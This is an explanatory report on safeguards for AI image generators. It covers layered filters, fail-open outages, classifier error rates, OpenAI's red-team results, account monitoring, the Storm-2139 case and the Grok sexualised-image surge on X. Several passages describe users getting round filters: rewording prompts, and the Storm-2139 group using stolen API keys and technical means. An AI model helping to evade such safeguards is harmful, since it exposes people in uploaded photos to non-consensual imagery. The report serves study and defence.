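# Fail-safes and long-term monitoring for AI image generators: what has been tried and how well it works

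## How image generators work and where they can be stopped

An AI image generator turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Most current generators can also edit an uploaded photograph as the prompt asks. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Most of this is ordinary work such as flyers and product photos, but some users make sexual images of people who never agreed to them, sexual images of children, or false evidence of events that never happened. Generators can also cause harm without any bad intent, for example when a request for "a CEO" nearly always produces a man. What providers, platforms and governments can do about these harms depends on how the software produces a picture and whose computer it runs on.

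### From noise to picture

A generator learns from pictures paired with text. Microsoft's developers started with about 10 billion such pairs to build Mage-Flow, a small generator released in July 2026. *Mage-Flow* (2026) reports that they removed broken, blurry, watermarked, duplicate and sexual images and kept about 1.3 billion pairs. A second AI model then wrote new captions at several levels of detail, from a bare phrase to a description of the lighting and viewpoint, so that the generator would learn to follow both short and long prompts.

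The training method goes back to *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020). The training program mixes random noise into a picture and has a neural network estimate the noise. It then adjusts the network's parameters (also called weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes) to make the next estimate slightly better. The program repeats this with other pictures and other amounts of noise, from faint grain to pure static. A network that can estimate noise at every level can also make pictures. It starts from static, estimates the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 such steps.

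Later work made the process cheaper and easier to steer. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, ran it on a compressed version of the image. They also fed the prompt, converted into numbers, into the network at each step, so that every round of noise removal moves towards a picture that fits the words. Stable Diffusion, the best-known downloadable generator, uses this design. Mage-Flow uses a newer variant named rectified flow. If $z$ is the compressed picture and $\epsilon$ is noise, the network sees the blend

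$$z_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,\epsilon$$

where $t$ runs from 0 (the clean picture) to 1 (pure noise), and it learns to output $z-\epsilon$, the direction that leads from the noise to the picture. Generation starts at $t=1$ and follows the predicted direction back to $t=0$. The standard model takes 20 steps. A faster version takes 4 and finishes in 0.59 seconds on one data-centre graphics processor.

Some generators are instead autoregressive, meaning that they build a picture in sequence, with each piece depending on the earlier ones, much as a chatbot produces text. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generator inside the company's chat model this way. Both methods generate pictures rather than look up stored ones. Each run normally makes a new picture, so a list of known illegal images cannot contain it in advance.

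### Editing an uploaded photograph

A generator that works from text alone can draw a famous face that appeared often in its training pictures, but it cannot draw a particular stranger. An uploaded photograph removes that limit. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a single network that handles both cases. It models $p(x \mid y, c)$, the probability of a picture $x$ given a context image $y$ and an instruction $c$. With no context image, the network generates from the instruction alone. When the user supplies one, the software compresses it and places it beside the noisy picture in the network's input, where it remains available at every step.

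Mage-Flow's editing version works in much the same way. Its developers trained it on examples that each contained a source picture, an instruction and the desired result. They gathered about 90 million examples and kept the 45 million that at least two of three AI judges approved.

A good image-editing model changes only what the user asked it to change, and preserving faces matters most. Batifol and colleagues used face-recognition software to compare faces before and after an edit, and their model preserved them better than any other they tested. Preserving the face also makes a harmful edit convincing. Nudification, which means altering a picture of a clothed person so that they appear undressed, takes one photograph from a social media profile and one sentence. It can also be hard to tell the purpose of an edit from the wording of the request. "Put her in a bikini" may come from a shopper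 with her own photograph or from a pupil with a classmate's, so a useful check has to consider the picture and the words together.

### Six points of control

There are several points where someone can intervene in image generation, but how many remain depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider sees every request and can refuse it. *AI governance challenges part 2*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes closed hosted models as ones that users cannot examine, alter or copy. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model.

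| Point of control | What can happen there | Once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer removes unwanted images | The effect stays in the released model, but others can train it further on images of their choice |
| The model itself | The developer trains it not to make certain pictures | The effect stays until someone trains it away |
| Prompt and uploaded image | A filter refuses the request | The user can delete the filter |
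| Finished image | A filter withholds the picture | The user can delete the filter |
| The account | The provider reviews, warns or suspends the user | No account exists |
| Places where images spread | Platforms, app stores and web hosts remove images or apps | Unaffected |

*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports a controlled experiment that supports starting with the training data. Its researchers trained the same generator under seven conditions, varying the size of the training set from 100,000 to 8 million images and the share of unsafe images from 0% to 9.6%. They then made 10,000 pictures with each resulting model and scored them with four separate classifiers, models that sort images into allowed and prohibited. They found that generators trained on more unsafe images produced more unsafe pictures. But cleaning a very large collection is difficult. If one in a thousand of Mage-Flow's 1.3 billion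 retained images had slipped past the filter for sexual content, the training set would still contain 1.3 million sexual images.

Developers can also train the model to avoid certain output. Batifol and colleagues used filtering and adversarial training against non-consensual intimate images (real or generated sexual images of an identifiable person who did not agree to them) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether photographed or generated. Changes to the data or the model are slow because they can require new data and another round of training. A provider can add or change a filter on requests and results much faster, as Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*.

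Hosted services therefore rely heavily on filters, usually several in a row (layered safeguards) so that one can catch what another misses. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes such a sequence. A language model checks the request against the company's policies before it reaches the generator. A second model then checks the text and any uploaded image, and later the finished picture, and can block at either stage. OpenAI also adds a provenance record (signed data in the file about how the picture was made) and a watermark (a signal hidden in the pixels) to the pictures that leave its service.

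These later checks can't be enforced on someone who runs the model at home. Mage-Flow needs 18 to 20 gigabytes of graphics memory, and its developers recommend it for desktop use. On Microsoft's hosted service, by contrast, only customers the company has approved can turn the filters off entirely, according to *Content filtering*. The developer of an open-weight model has its last reliable chance to restrict the model before release. After that, control passes largely to the places where people get the software and share the pictures.

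### When a check breaks down

Filters are software and sometimes fail. If a generator sends a prompt to its filter service and the service times out, the generator must either refuse the request or continue without the check. A system that refuses is fail-safe, meaning that it moves to a safe state when one of its parts fails, while a system that continues is said to fail open.

Microsoft documents a case of the second kind. Its *Content filtering overview* states that if the filter on the Azure OpenAI service is down or too slow, "your request still completes without content filtering". The reply carries the ordinary success code, along with an error message indicating that the content was not filtered. Microsoft advises developers to check for this message, which lets them restore the fail-safe by withholding the result. Without that check, they will show unfiltered output without noticing.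 The same filtering system covers image generators, but Microsoft's example is a text request, and it gives no separate one for images.

Failing open is commercially attractive because the service can keep filling ordinary requests while its filter is down. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 1,000 of them abusive. A ten-minute filter outage would affect about 6,900 requests, about seven of them abusive. Failing closed would stop those seven but also turn away nearly 6,900 ordinary requests. However, the number of abusive requests could rise far above seven if people learned that the filter was down.

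### Kinds of response and kinds of harm

Prevention keeps a harmful image from reaching anyone, either because the model cannot make it or because a filter blocks it. Detection finds abuse that prevention missed. It includes post-deployment monitoring, in which the provider or outsiders observe how people use a released system and the effects of that use. Containment limits the damage afterwards. A platform can take images down, and a provider can suspend an account or withdraw a faulty feature (rollback). The distinction matters when judging a safeguard, because one that does not prevent harm may still help with detection. For example, a watermark does not stop harmful images from being made or shared, but it may help a newspaper identify a fake.

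The harms also differ in whether anyone intends them. Hao and colleagues distinguish misuse, in which the user wants a prohibited picture, from harmful output that appears in response to a neutral prompt. They treat stereotypes and the absence of whole groups from generated pictures as a further problem. A filter that judges one picture at a time is poorly suited to detecting this last problem, because no single picture of a male chief executive breaks a rule and the skew shows only across hundreds of them. Filters can do even less about doubt over genuine photographs, since it can spread among people who have never used a generator. Hao and colleagues also warn that automated moderation may add to the unintended harm by blocking a disproportionate amount of content about marginalised groups.

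### Why most blocks can be wrong

Two numbers describe a filter's accuracy. Recall is the share of truly prohibited items that it catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Suppose that the hypothetical service above has a filter with a recall of 96% and a false positive rate of 1%. One day looks like this:

| | Abusive requests | Harmless requests | Total |
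|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 960 | 9,990 | 10,950 |
| Passed | 40 | 989,010 | 989,050 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 960 of the 10,950 blocks are correct, about 9 in 100, because the base rate, the share of requests that are abusive, is so low. Harmless requests outnumber abusive ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly blocking 1% of them produces ten times as many blocks as there are abusive requests. On a test set where half the prompts were abusive, 99 in 100 of the same filter's blocks would be correct. For half the blocks on the live service to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

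A user whose request is wrongly blocked loses one picture, and many providers will accept that. Human review is harder to afford, because checking a day's blocks at 30 seconds each takes 91 hours, the work of eleven or twelve people, and about ten in every eleven cases turn out to be harmless. This review also doesn't find the 40 abusive requests that passed, which are mixed in with 989,050 others. A reviewer who sampled 10,000 passed requests at random would find none of the 40 on two days out of three. Providers need other leads, such as complaints from victims or an account's history. OpenAI generates more than 400 million images a day. If each came from one request, a 1% false positive rate would mean over 4 million wrong blocks daily, too many for any staff to review.

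A second filter can reduce either missed abuse or wrong blocks, depending on how the provider combines it with the first. The figures here assume that both filters have the same error rates and make mistakes independently. If either filter can block a request, fewer than 2 abusive requests a day get through, but wrong blocks double to almost 20,000. If both must agree, 9 in 10 blocks are correct, but 78 abusive requests a day get through. A provider might use the first rule to block pictures and the second to choose which cases to send to staff. Real filters often make the same mistakes, so the actual gain is smaller. Recall also drops when people adapt. The Centre for Future Generations notes that users can reword their prompts until one gets through.

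Suspending accounts requires even stronger evidence. If every request in the example came from a different person, a rule of suspending users after one block would suspend 9,990 innocent users a day along with 960 abusers. A simple running count of blocks also fails, because someone who makes ten harmless pictures a day sends 300 requests a month and can expect about three false flags. The share of a user's requests that the filter flags and the severity of the flagged content are better guides than the number of flags. Even these can mislead, because false flags are not independent. A swimwear designer or a medical illustrator may trip the same filter every working day, which will look like persistent abuse. A person therefore has to look at the pictures before the account is suspended. OpenAI's system card describes account suspension only for biological misuse. In that area, the company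 combines automated detection with human reviewers and suspends accounts in some cases when it finds an ongoing pattern.

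## OpenAI's layered filters and account monitoring

The 96% recall in the worked example above is close to what OpenAI measured in April 2026. The company wrote prompts meant to make its new image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, produce prohibited pictures. In the standard mode, its filters caught 96.1% of the pictures that broke its rules. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's risks, tests and safeguards, also gives results for each layer of filtering, so readers can work out how much a second filter adds to the first.

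### One request, four checks

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a neighbour and asks for a realistic picture of the man in handcuffs outside a police station. Safety classifiers check the request before it goes to the image generator, and the system refuses it if they find that it breaks OpenAI's policies. This request might pass, since an actor could reasonably ask for the same scene with a photograph of himself.

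A monitor then checks both the instruction and the photograph, and stops the process if either violates policy. OpenAI calls this monitor a safety reasoning model because the company trained it to reason about the content policies.

If the request gets through, the generator makes the picture and the same monitor checks it before the user sees it. This check matters because a generator fills in details that the prompt left open, so a request for a crowded beach may produce a picture that contains nudity.

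In offline review, software and staff check past activity, after the user has received an answer, for signs of misuse that are not apparent from any single request. If a user asked for twenty compromising pictures of the same neighbour, a review of the account could in principle detect the pattern even if each picture looked acceptable alone.

OpenAI does not say what happens to a request when the monitor is down, so it is unclear whether this arrangement is fail-safe or, like the filter on Microsoft's Azure service, fails open.

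### The April test

OpenAI ran 3,112 adversarial prompts in two modes, covering every category of harm that it tracks, such as violence and sexual content. Instant mode draws the picture straight away, while in thinking mode the model reasons about the request first and can search the web. Few of the first thinking-mode pictures broke the rules, so OpenAI ran the same prompts again until it had 6,944 pictures, to measure recall more accurately.

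OpenAI had an AI grader judge each picture ten times and used the consensus to determine whether it was in violation. For each picture in violation, OpenAI recorded whether the prompt layer would have blocked the request and whether the image layer, the safety reasoning model, would have blocked the result.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
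| Of these, caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer alone | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Share of all pictures that were harmless or caught | 99.1% | 99.2% |

On the live service, the prompt layer acts first. In instant mode, it would have stopped 529 of the 685 violating pictures before the generator drew anything. The image layer would have checked the other 156 and caught 129, leaving 27 that both layers missed. It therefore catches 83% of the violating pictures that reach it, a little below the 87.3% it caught on the full set.

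### Lower recall, same result

The filters missed one violating picture in eight in thinking mode, compared with one in twenty-five in instant mode. Yet the share of prompts that ended with a violating picture getting through was almost the same, 0.84% in thinking mode and 0.87% in instant mode, because thinking mode made fewer violating pictures to begin with. OpenAI trained the thinking model to use what it calls safe completions, in which the model responds to an adversarial request by drawing a harmless version of it. Out of 10,000 adversarial prompts, instant mode would produce about 2,200 violating pictures, of which the filters would let through 87. Thinking mode would produce about 670, of which the filters would let through 84.

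OpenAI explains why there were fewer violating pictures but not why recall was lower. Recall probably fell because the model has learned to recognise the most blatant prohibited requests, which are also the easiest for filters to catch, so the pictures that remain are the hard cases. The prompt layer's recall fell by 29 percentage points and the image layer's by only 10, which is consistent with the remaining requests having innocent-looking wording. Alternatively, the thinking model's reasoning and web searches may add prohibited details that were not in the prompt, leaving a prompt filter little to detect.

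Whatever the reason, the safeguards overlap. Thinking mode produced 70% fewer violating pictures, but the filters caught a smaller share of those, which erased nearly all of the gain. If the filters had kept their 96.1% recall on the thinking model's pictures, about 26 violating pictures per 10,000 prompts would have got through instead of 84. A developer who measured the model and the filters separately and multiplied the results would therefore have expected about a third of the failures that occurred. The comparison is not a clean experiment, since the two modes differ in more than this training.

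The training matters more when the filters fail. With no filter, 22.0% of these prompts would have produced a violating image in instant mode and 6.7% in thinking mode.

### Do the two filters miss the same pictures?

A second filter helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. In instant mode the image layer missed 87 of the 685 violating pictures and the prompt layer missed 156. If these mistakes were independent, the expected number that both layers missed would be

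$$685 \times \frac{87}{685} \times \frac{156}{685} \approx 20$$

OpenAI found 27 cases that both layers missed. In thinking mode, the image layer missed 107 of 464 cases and the prompt layer missed 242. If the layers' misses were independent, both would have missed about 56 of the same cases, and OpenAI found 58.

The two filters are therefore close to independent on this test, perhaps because one checks words and the other mainly checks pixels. The seven extra misses in instant mode suggest a slight overlap. In that mode, the prompt layer caught 78% of the pictures that the image layer also caught, but only 69% of those that the image layer missed. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty, so the evidence is weak. In thinking mode, chance could easily explain the difference.

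This result holds for a fixed list of prompts. Someone who rewords a request after each refusal will tend to succeed with wording that exploits weaknesses in both filters. Against a persistent user, both filters could therefore fail together much more often than 27 times in 685, and a test with prompts written in advance can't measure that rate. Outside testers in 2026 still obtained prohibited images from OpenAI's and Google's models.

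### The grader and the missing error rate

OpenAI wrote the prompts, ran the filters and supplied the grader. Grading each picture ten times evens out random errors, but it does not correct for violations that the grader and the monitor both consistently miss. If the grader accepts a prohibited picture, that picture is counted as harmless and left out of the recall figure. The grader accepted 2,427 of the instant-mode pictures. If 1 in 100 of those broke the rules and the filters also passed them, 51 violating pictures would have got through, nearly double the published 27.

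OpenAI stresses that the prompts do not resemble real traffic, because it wrote them to provoke violations. Most users never ask for prohibited pictures, so the share of such pictures among all those made with Images 2.0 is presumably far below 1%.

More seriously, OpenAI did not publish a false positive rate for Images 2.0 or its successor, Images 2.5. The 99% figure does not measure false positives, since a system that refused every request would score 100%. Safe completions make wrong interventions harder to count, because a model that replaces a risky picture with a milder one may do the same to a harmless request. The user may then get a disappointing picture without any sign of a block.

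In March 2025, OpenAI published figures on wrong refusals by GPT-4o's image generator. It hired outside testers to attack the system and turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. It also tested the system on synthetic conversations and on prompts based on real-world use. It scored each set twice, once with only the filters on prompts and pictures, and once with the chat model also able to refuse requests.

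| Test prompts | Safeguards | Unsafe output | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| From outside testers | Filters only | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| | Filters and chat model | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic | Filters only | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| | Filters and chat model | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world use | Filters only | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| | Filters and chat model | 6.8% | 0.7% |

On the outside testers' prompts, letting the chat model refuse removed about a third of the unsafe output but more than doubled the wrong refusals. The rate of wrong refusals was far lower on the realistic prompts, under 1%, probably because fewer of the harmless ones were borderline. A false positive rate depends on the harmless requests in the test as well as on the filter, so a provider has to test ordinary requests to show how its filters treat ordinary users. The realistic prompts came closest to ordinary requests, although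 OpenAI drew them from across the safety categories.

The same 2025 document describes a case in which OpenAI deliberately accepted wrong refusals. At launch it did not allow users to edit realistic photographs of children, so it needed a classifier to tell children from adults in uploaded pictures. It tuned the classifier to label doubtful cases as "child". On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the realistic children but only 78% of the realistic adults, and one in five of its "child" labels was wrong. Young-looking adults were particularly affected, because the system could refuse to edit their own photographs.

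### What changed in September

OpenAI's September 2026 card for Images 2.5 describes much the same sequence of checks, except that a language model now performs the first step instead of the safety classifiers. A further check examines the uploaded picture and the prompt together to find malicious edits like the one of the neighbour in handcuffs.

OpenAI also replaced recall for each layer with figures for three outcomes: the system produced a safe picture, blocked an unsafe one, or showed an unsafe one. Readers can't repeat the independence calculation with these figures, but they can see how the safeguards perform on different kinds of harm. The table gives selected figures for Sunburst, one of the two versions of Images 2.5, with the older model for comparison.

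| Kind of prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Unsafe picture shown, Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |

Flare, the other version, showed an unsafe picture for 1.41% of all prompts. Images 2.0 did so for 1.64% in this test and 0.87% in April's instant-mode test. OpenAI changed its testing method between the two, so the higher figure does not mean the older model got worse. Because a change of test can almost double the reported failure rate, it is risky to compare figures from different cards or companies.

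The system turned nine in ten political prompts into safe pictures, but only one in ten sexual prompts. Most political prompts would therefore do no harm during a filter outage. Almost all the protection against sexual prompts comes from blocking, so if the filter failed and let prompts through, the service would be exposed to the kind of abuse that most often targets real people.

OpenAI tested all the differences between the models in the rate of unsafe pictures shown, including the overall decline, and found none statistically significant. The test sets may have been small. The smallest set that fits the published percentages for extremism is 39 prompts. If that was the size, the 0.00% means no failures in 39 attempts, a result that a system with a true failure rate of 7% would achieve about one time in seventeen. For sexual prompts, the smallest set that fits is 193, in which case the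 fall from 2.07% to 0.52% is from four pictures to one. OpenAI also cautions that its automated labels may contain errors.

These figures are for an earlier version. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced the next release on November 4, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for it.

### Pictures that contain dangerous instructions

Besides depicting prohibited content, an image generator can do harm by producing diagrams that teach people how to do dangerous things. OpenAI prompted Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances like biotoxins. A bioweapons expert reviewed the results and, in a limited number of cases, judged them accurate enough to potentially help a novice.

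OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it would use for a model with high capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for capabilities that could cause severe harm. It wrote an image-specific version of its biological safety policy, which the monitor applies to everything that enters or leaves the generator. OpenAI assembled 772 images in this risk category to test the monitor. It reported that recall and precision (the share of flagged items that violate the policy) were comparable to those of its text filters, but gave no figure for either. Measuring precision also requires harmless images, and OpenAI did not say how many it used.

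For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted tests it normally gives to language models. The generator had to draw a picture containing its written working and a final answer, and OpenAI graded only the answer. Neither version of the model reached the threshold for high capability in biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. Its offline review for biology uses reasoning models with advanced biological knowledge, and the image monitor's findings are part of the evidence on whether an account shows continuing misuse.

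### From single requests to accounts

Account monitoring can succeed where filters fail because repeated attempts leave a record of blocked requests. In instant mode, OpenAI's adversarial prompts had an average 0.87% chance of producing a violating picture that got past the filters. If every attempt independently had that chance, a user would need about 80 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. By then the filters would have blocked about 17 of the user's requests. An ordinary user of the hypothetical service with a 1% false positive rate would have about one request in 80 blocked. That difference would justify a closer look at the account, even though a single block is weak evidence.

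OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company's tools for detecting possible violations include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, user reports, and hash matching, which compares a short fingerprint of an image with fingerprints of known illegal images. Staff may review what these tools flag. OpenAI can then warn the user, prevent them from sharing certain content, limit their access or close the account, depending on how severe the violation was and whether the user has broken the rules before. Users can appeal these decisions.

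OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that people do the review because software may detect a warning sign without understanding what the user intends. It deals mainly with threats of violence in ChatGPT, but the problem is the same for images. Reviewers read the surrounding conversation and look at the user's behaviour over time. After a ban, OpenAI may also close the user's other accounts and try to detect new ones, which matters because a person with several accounts can spread failed attempts across them. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

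EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* describes penalties for users who ask for CSAM, which can escalate from a warning to a temporary suspension and, after repeated violations, permanent removal. A warning may deter someone who was testing the limits, but a determined abuser who receives one learns that the company has noticed and may switch to another account or to a model run on their own computer.

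OpenAI's users were making 4 billion images a week by November 2026, so which accounts a person looks at depends almost entirely on automated flags.

There is little public evidence of how well the process works. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure is not specific to images. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison. A rise the next quarter could reflect more abuse, better detection or a lower threshold for referral. To judge how well OpenAI monitors image abuse, outsiders would need to know how many accounts it suspended for that abuse, how many suspensions it reversed on appeal and how many suspended users came back. The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*.

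### When the account belongs to someone else

Suspending an account stops an abuser only if the abuser owns it. In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was generating illicit content with API keys that belonged to customers of its Azure OpenAI service. An API key is a code sent with each request to identify the customer's account, so anyone who obtains it can send requests as that customer. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that Microsoft's investigation found the thieves had collected the keys from public websites.

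Microsoft attributes the theft to a network it tracks as Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members used the exposed credentials to get into customers' accounts and then resold the access. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, Microsoft alleges that they made images with OpenAI's DALL-E generator on its service, and that these included misogynistic pictures and intimate images of celebrities who had not consented. The complaint also alleges that the group used technical means to get around Microsoft's safeguards.

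Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in December 2024. TechTarget's *Microsoft targets AI deepfake cybercrime network in lawsuit* reports that the company announced the case on January 10, 2025. The court issued a temporary restraining order that let Microsoft seize a web domain connected with the operation. ChannelE2E's *Microsoft sues hackers over alleged use of breached Azure OpenAI services* explains that Microsoft could then redirect the domain's traffic to a server run by its Digital Crimes Unit. Microsoft also had a code repository taken offline, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes*.

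In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Its amended complaint alleges that the man in Iran controlled a website, code repositories and stolen keys.

The action disrupted the group's infrastructure and identified some of the people Microsoft accuses. These were early steps in a civil case, and a restraining order does not establish that the allegations are true. Seizing one domain does not prevent people from setting up another, or remove copies of the software that others already have. A US court can transfer a domain quickly but has much less power over a defendant in Iran. More than four months passed between the discovery and the lawsuit, so a court case is no substitute for cancelling a stolen key as soon as someone notices the theft.

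The case also shows why a provider should find out who is behind abusive requests before it punishes an account holder. Closing the accounts would have stopped the thieves from using the stolen keys, but it would also have cut off customers who had mistakenly left a key where others could find it. Replacing the keys solves the problem with much less disruption to customers.

### The privacy objection

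Every safeguard in this section requires a company to examine what people type and upload, and much of that is private. Users edit family photographs and medical pictures, or create images of sexual fantasies they would show no one. A critic can object that checking everyone's requests to find a few abusers treats all users as suspects. The objection is stronger because abuse is rare, so most of the people whose flagged material staff review may have done nothing wrong. Some users will also avoid legitimate requests, such as artwork about abuse they suffered, if they think a stranger may read them.

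OpenAI replies that its reviewers have limited access to user information, work within secure systems and must follow confidentiality and data protection requirements. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also promise monitoring "with privacy safeguards in place and clear review processes". These safeguards address the worry that staff will handle private material carelessly, but not the objection to examining everyone's requests at all. OpenAI's description of the process doesn't state how many conversations staff read or how many of those turned out to be harmless.

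A better defence of the checks is that they protect the person in the uploaded photograph. The neighbour in the handcuffs example has a privacy interest too, but unlike the user, he never agreed to the service's terms and doesn't know the picture exists. Only the provider can stop the edit before it happens. This argument is strong for filters, which can check a request and then discard it, but weaker for account monitoring, which needs a record of each person's requests over weeks or months.

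A provider could store only the flags and delete the prompts and pictures. That would reduce the damage from a data leak and leave less for curious staff to see. But a reviewer could no longer check whether a swimwear designer with forty flags was just doing her job, and she would have no evidence to support an appeal.

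## Grok on X: sexualised images and the attempts to stop them

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in pictures. The account posted the results where anyone could find them, so researchers could count them and test the restrictions that X announced. Outsiders see little of how people abuse ChatGPT, because it shows a picture only to the user who asked for it.

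### How the images spread

xAI launched its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, in 2025 with a "spicy mode" that can make adult content, according to Fortune (2026). In late December Musk announced a feature that let X users edit pictures posted on the platform with one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) dates the surge in use to December 29. Users could also write to Grok's public account and ask it to change a photograph. A stranger could now alter a picture that someone else had posted, and the result went up on the same network where that person's friends and colleagues might see it.

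Demand jumped on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31 and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date, about fourteen times as many.

X's safety team responded on January 3 by blaming the users who wrote the prompts and reminding them that they risked suspension and legal consequences, but it announced no change to Grok (Ars Technica, *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, 2026). Punishing accounts was a poor remedy because each picture was already public before anyone could review the account behind it. Staff could not have checked every image either. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025,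 according to a report cited in Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Grok's account was posting about 490,000 images a day, and checking each one for 30 seconds would have taken about 500 people working eight-hour shifts.

Fortune reported that on January 6 Grok still accepted requests such as "put her in a transparent bikini". That day X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but he did not mention the images.

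### Counting the images

Three groups measured how much of this output was sexual. The nonprofit AI Forensics was the first. It collected 20,000 of the account's images and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them (Bouchaud, 2026, *Grok Unleashed*). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online hate and disinformation, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from 4.6 million. The Times ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to pick out those containing women and the other to judge whether those images were sexual. Reporters then checked a selection by hand.

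| | Images posted | Images examined | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% | None |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 (sample from January 1 to 7) | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 | Sexualised, photorealistic images of anyone | 65% | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

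The two totals differ by 1.2 million. The Center's two extra days explain little of that, since they added only about 200,000 images of any kind. Most of the gap probably comes from what each group counted. The Times counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure. The Center counted men, women and children, and its definition of "sexualised" included anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as sexual poses. The results may be closer than they look. In Bouchaud's figures, about 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, so women in minimal attire made up roughly 43% of all the images, close to the Times' 41%.

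The Center's total depends on two things, the luck of the draw and the accuracy of its classifier. Each picture in the sample stands for about 231 on X. With a random sample of this size, chance would move the total by only about 30,000 either way. The classifier matters far more. The Center reports an accuracy of 95% on a measure called F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

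If precision and recall are both 95%, the false alarms and the misses cancel out and 3.0 million is right. But a classifier that caught every sexualised image and was wrong about one flag in ten would also score 95%, and the true total would then be about 2.7 million. If instead every flag was right but the classifier missed one sexualised image in ten, the total would be about 3.3 million, so the estimate would change by only about 10% in either case.

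The estimate for children is weaker because it is based on 101 images. Scaling up gives about 23,000, with sampling error putting the range at roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Staff checked these images by hand and kept only those in which the person was clearly under 18, which probably makes the count too low because it leaves out teenagers who could pass for adults. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, which goes further than the Center's estimate of sexualised images that appeared to depict children, under a definition that included swimwear. Some of those images would be illegal in most countries, but the Center did not assess how many.

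An earlier count made the problem look much smaller. The detection company Copyleaks found roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on December 31 in the stream it was watching, according to Indicator. The Center's average for the eleven days was 190 sexualised images a minute. Copyleaks called its figure conservative, and it tried to count only images made without consent, so the two figures measure different things.

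For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people before it closed in 2025, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. The comparison is loose because videos take more work to make than pictures. The forum's users also had to seek out a specialist site, while on X the tool was built into an app that people already had open.

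### What the counts leave out

Neither the Times nor the Center could measure consent. The Center did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, so its count of 3 million includes pictures that people made of themselves, pictures of people who do not exist, and edits of photographs that were already sexual. It also includes pictures like the one that led a woman to write "Immediately delete this" on January 5. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia later said Grok-generated content had victimised millions of people. The public counts cannot support that number, because they count images and one person may appear in hundreds.

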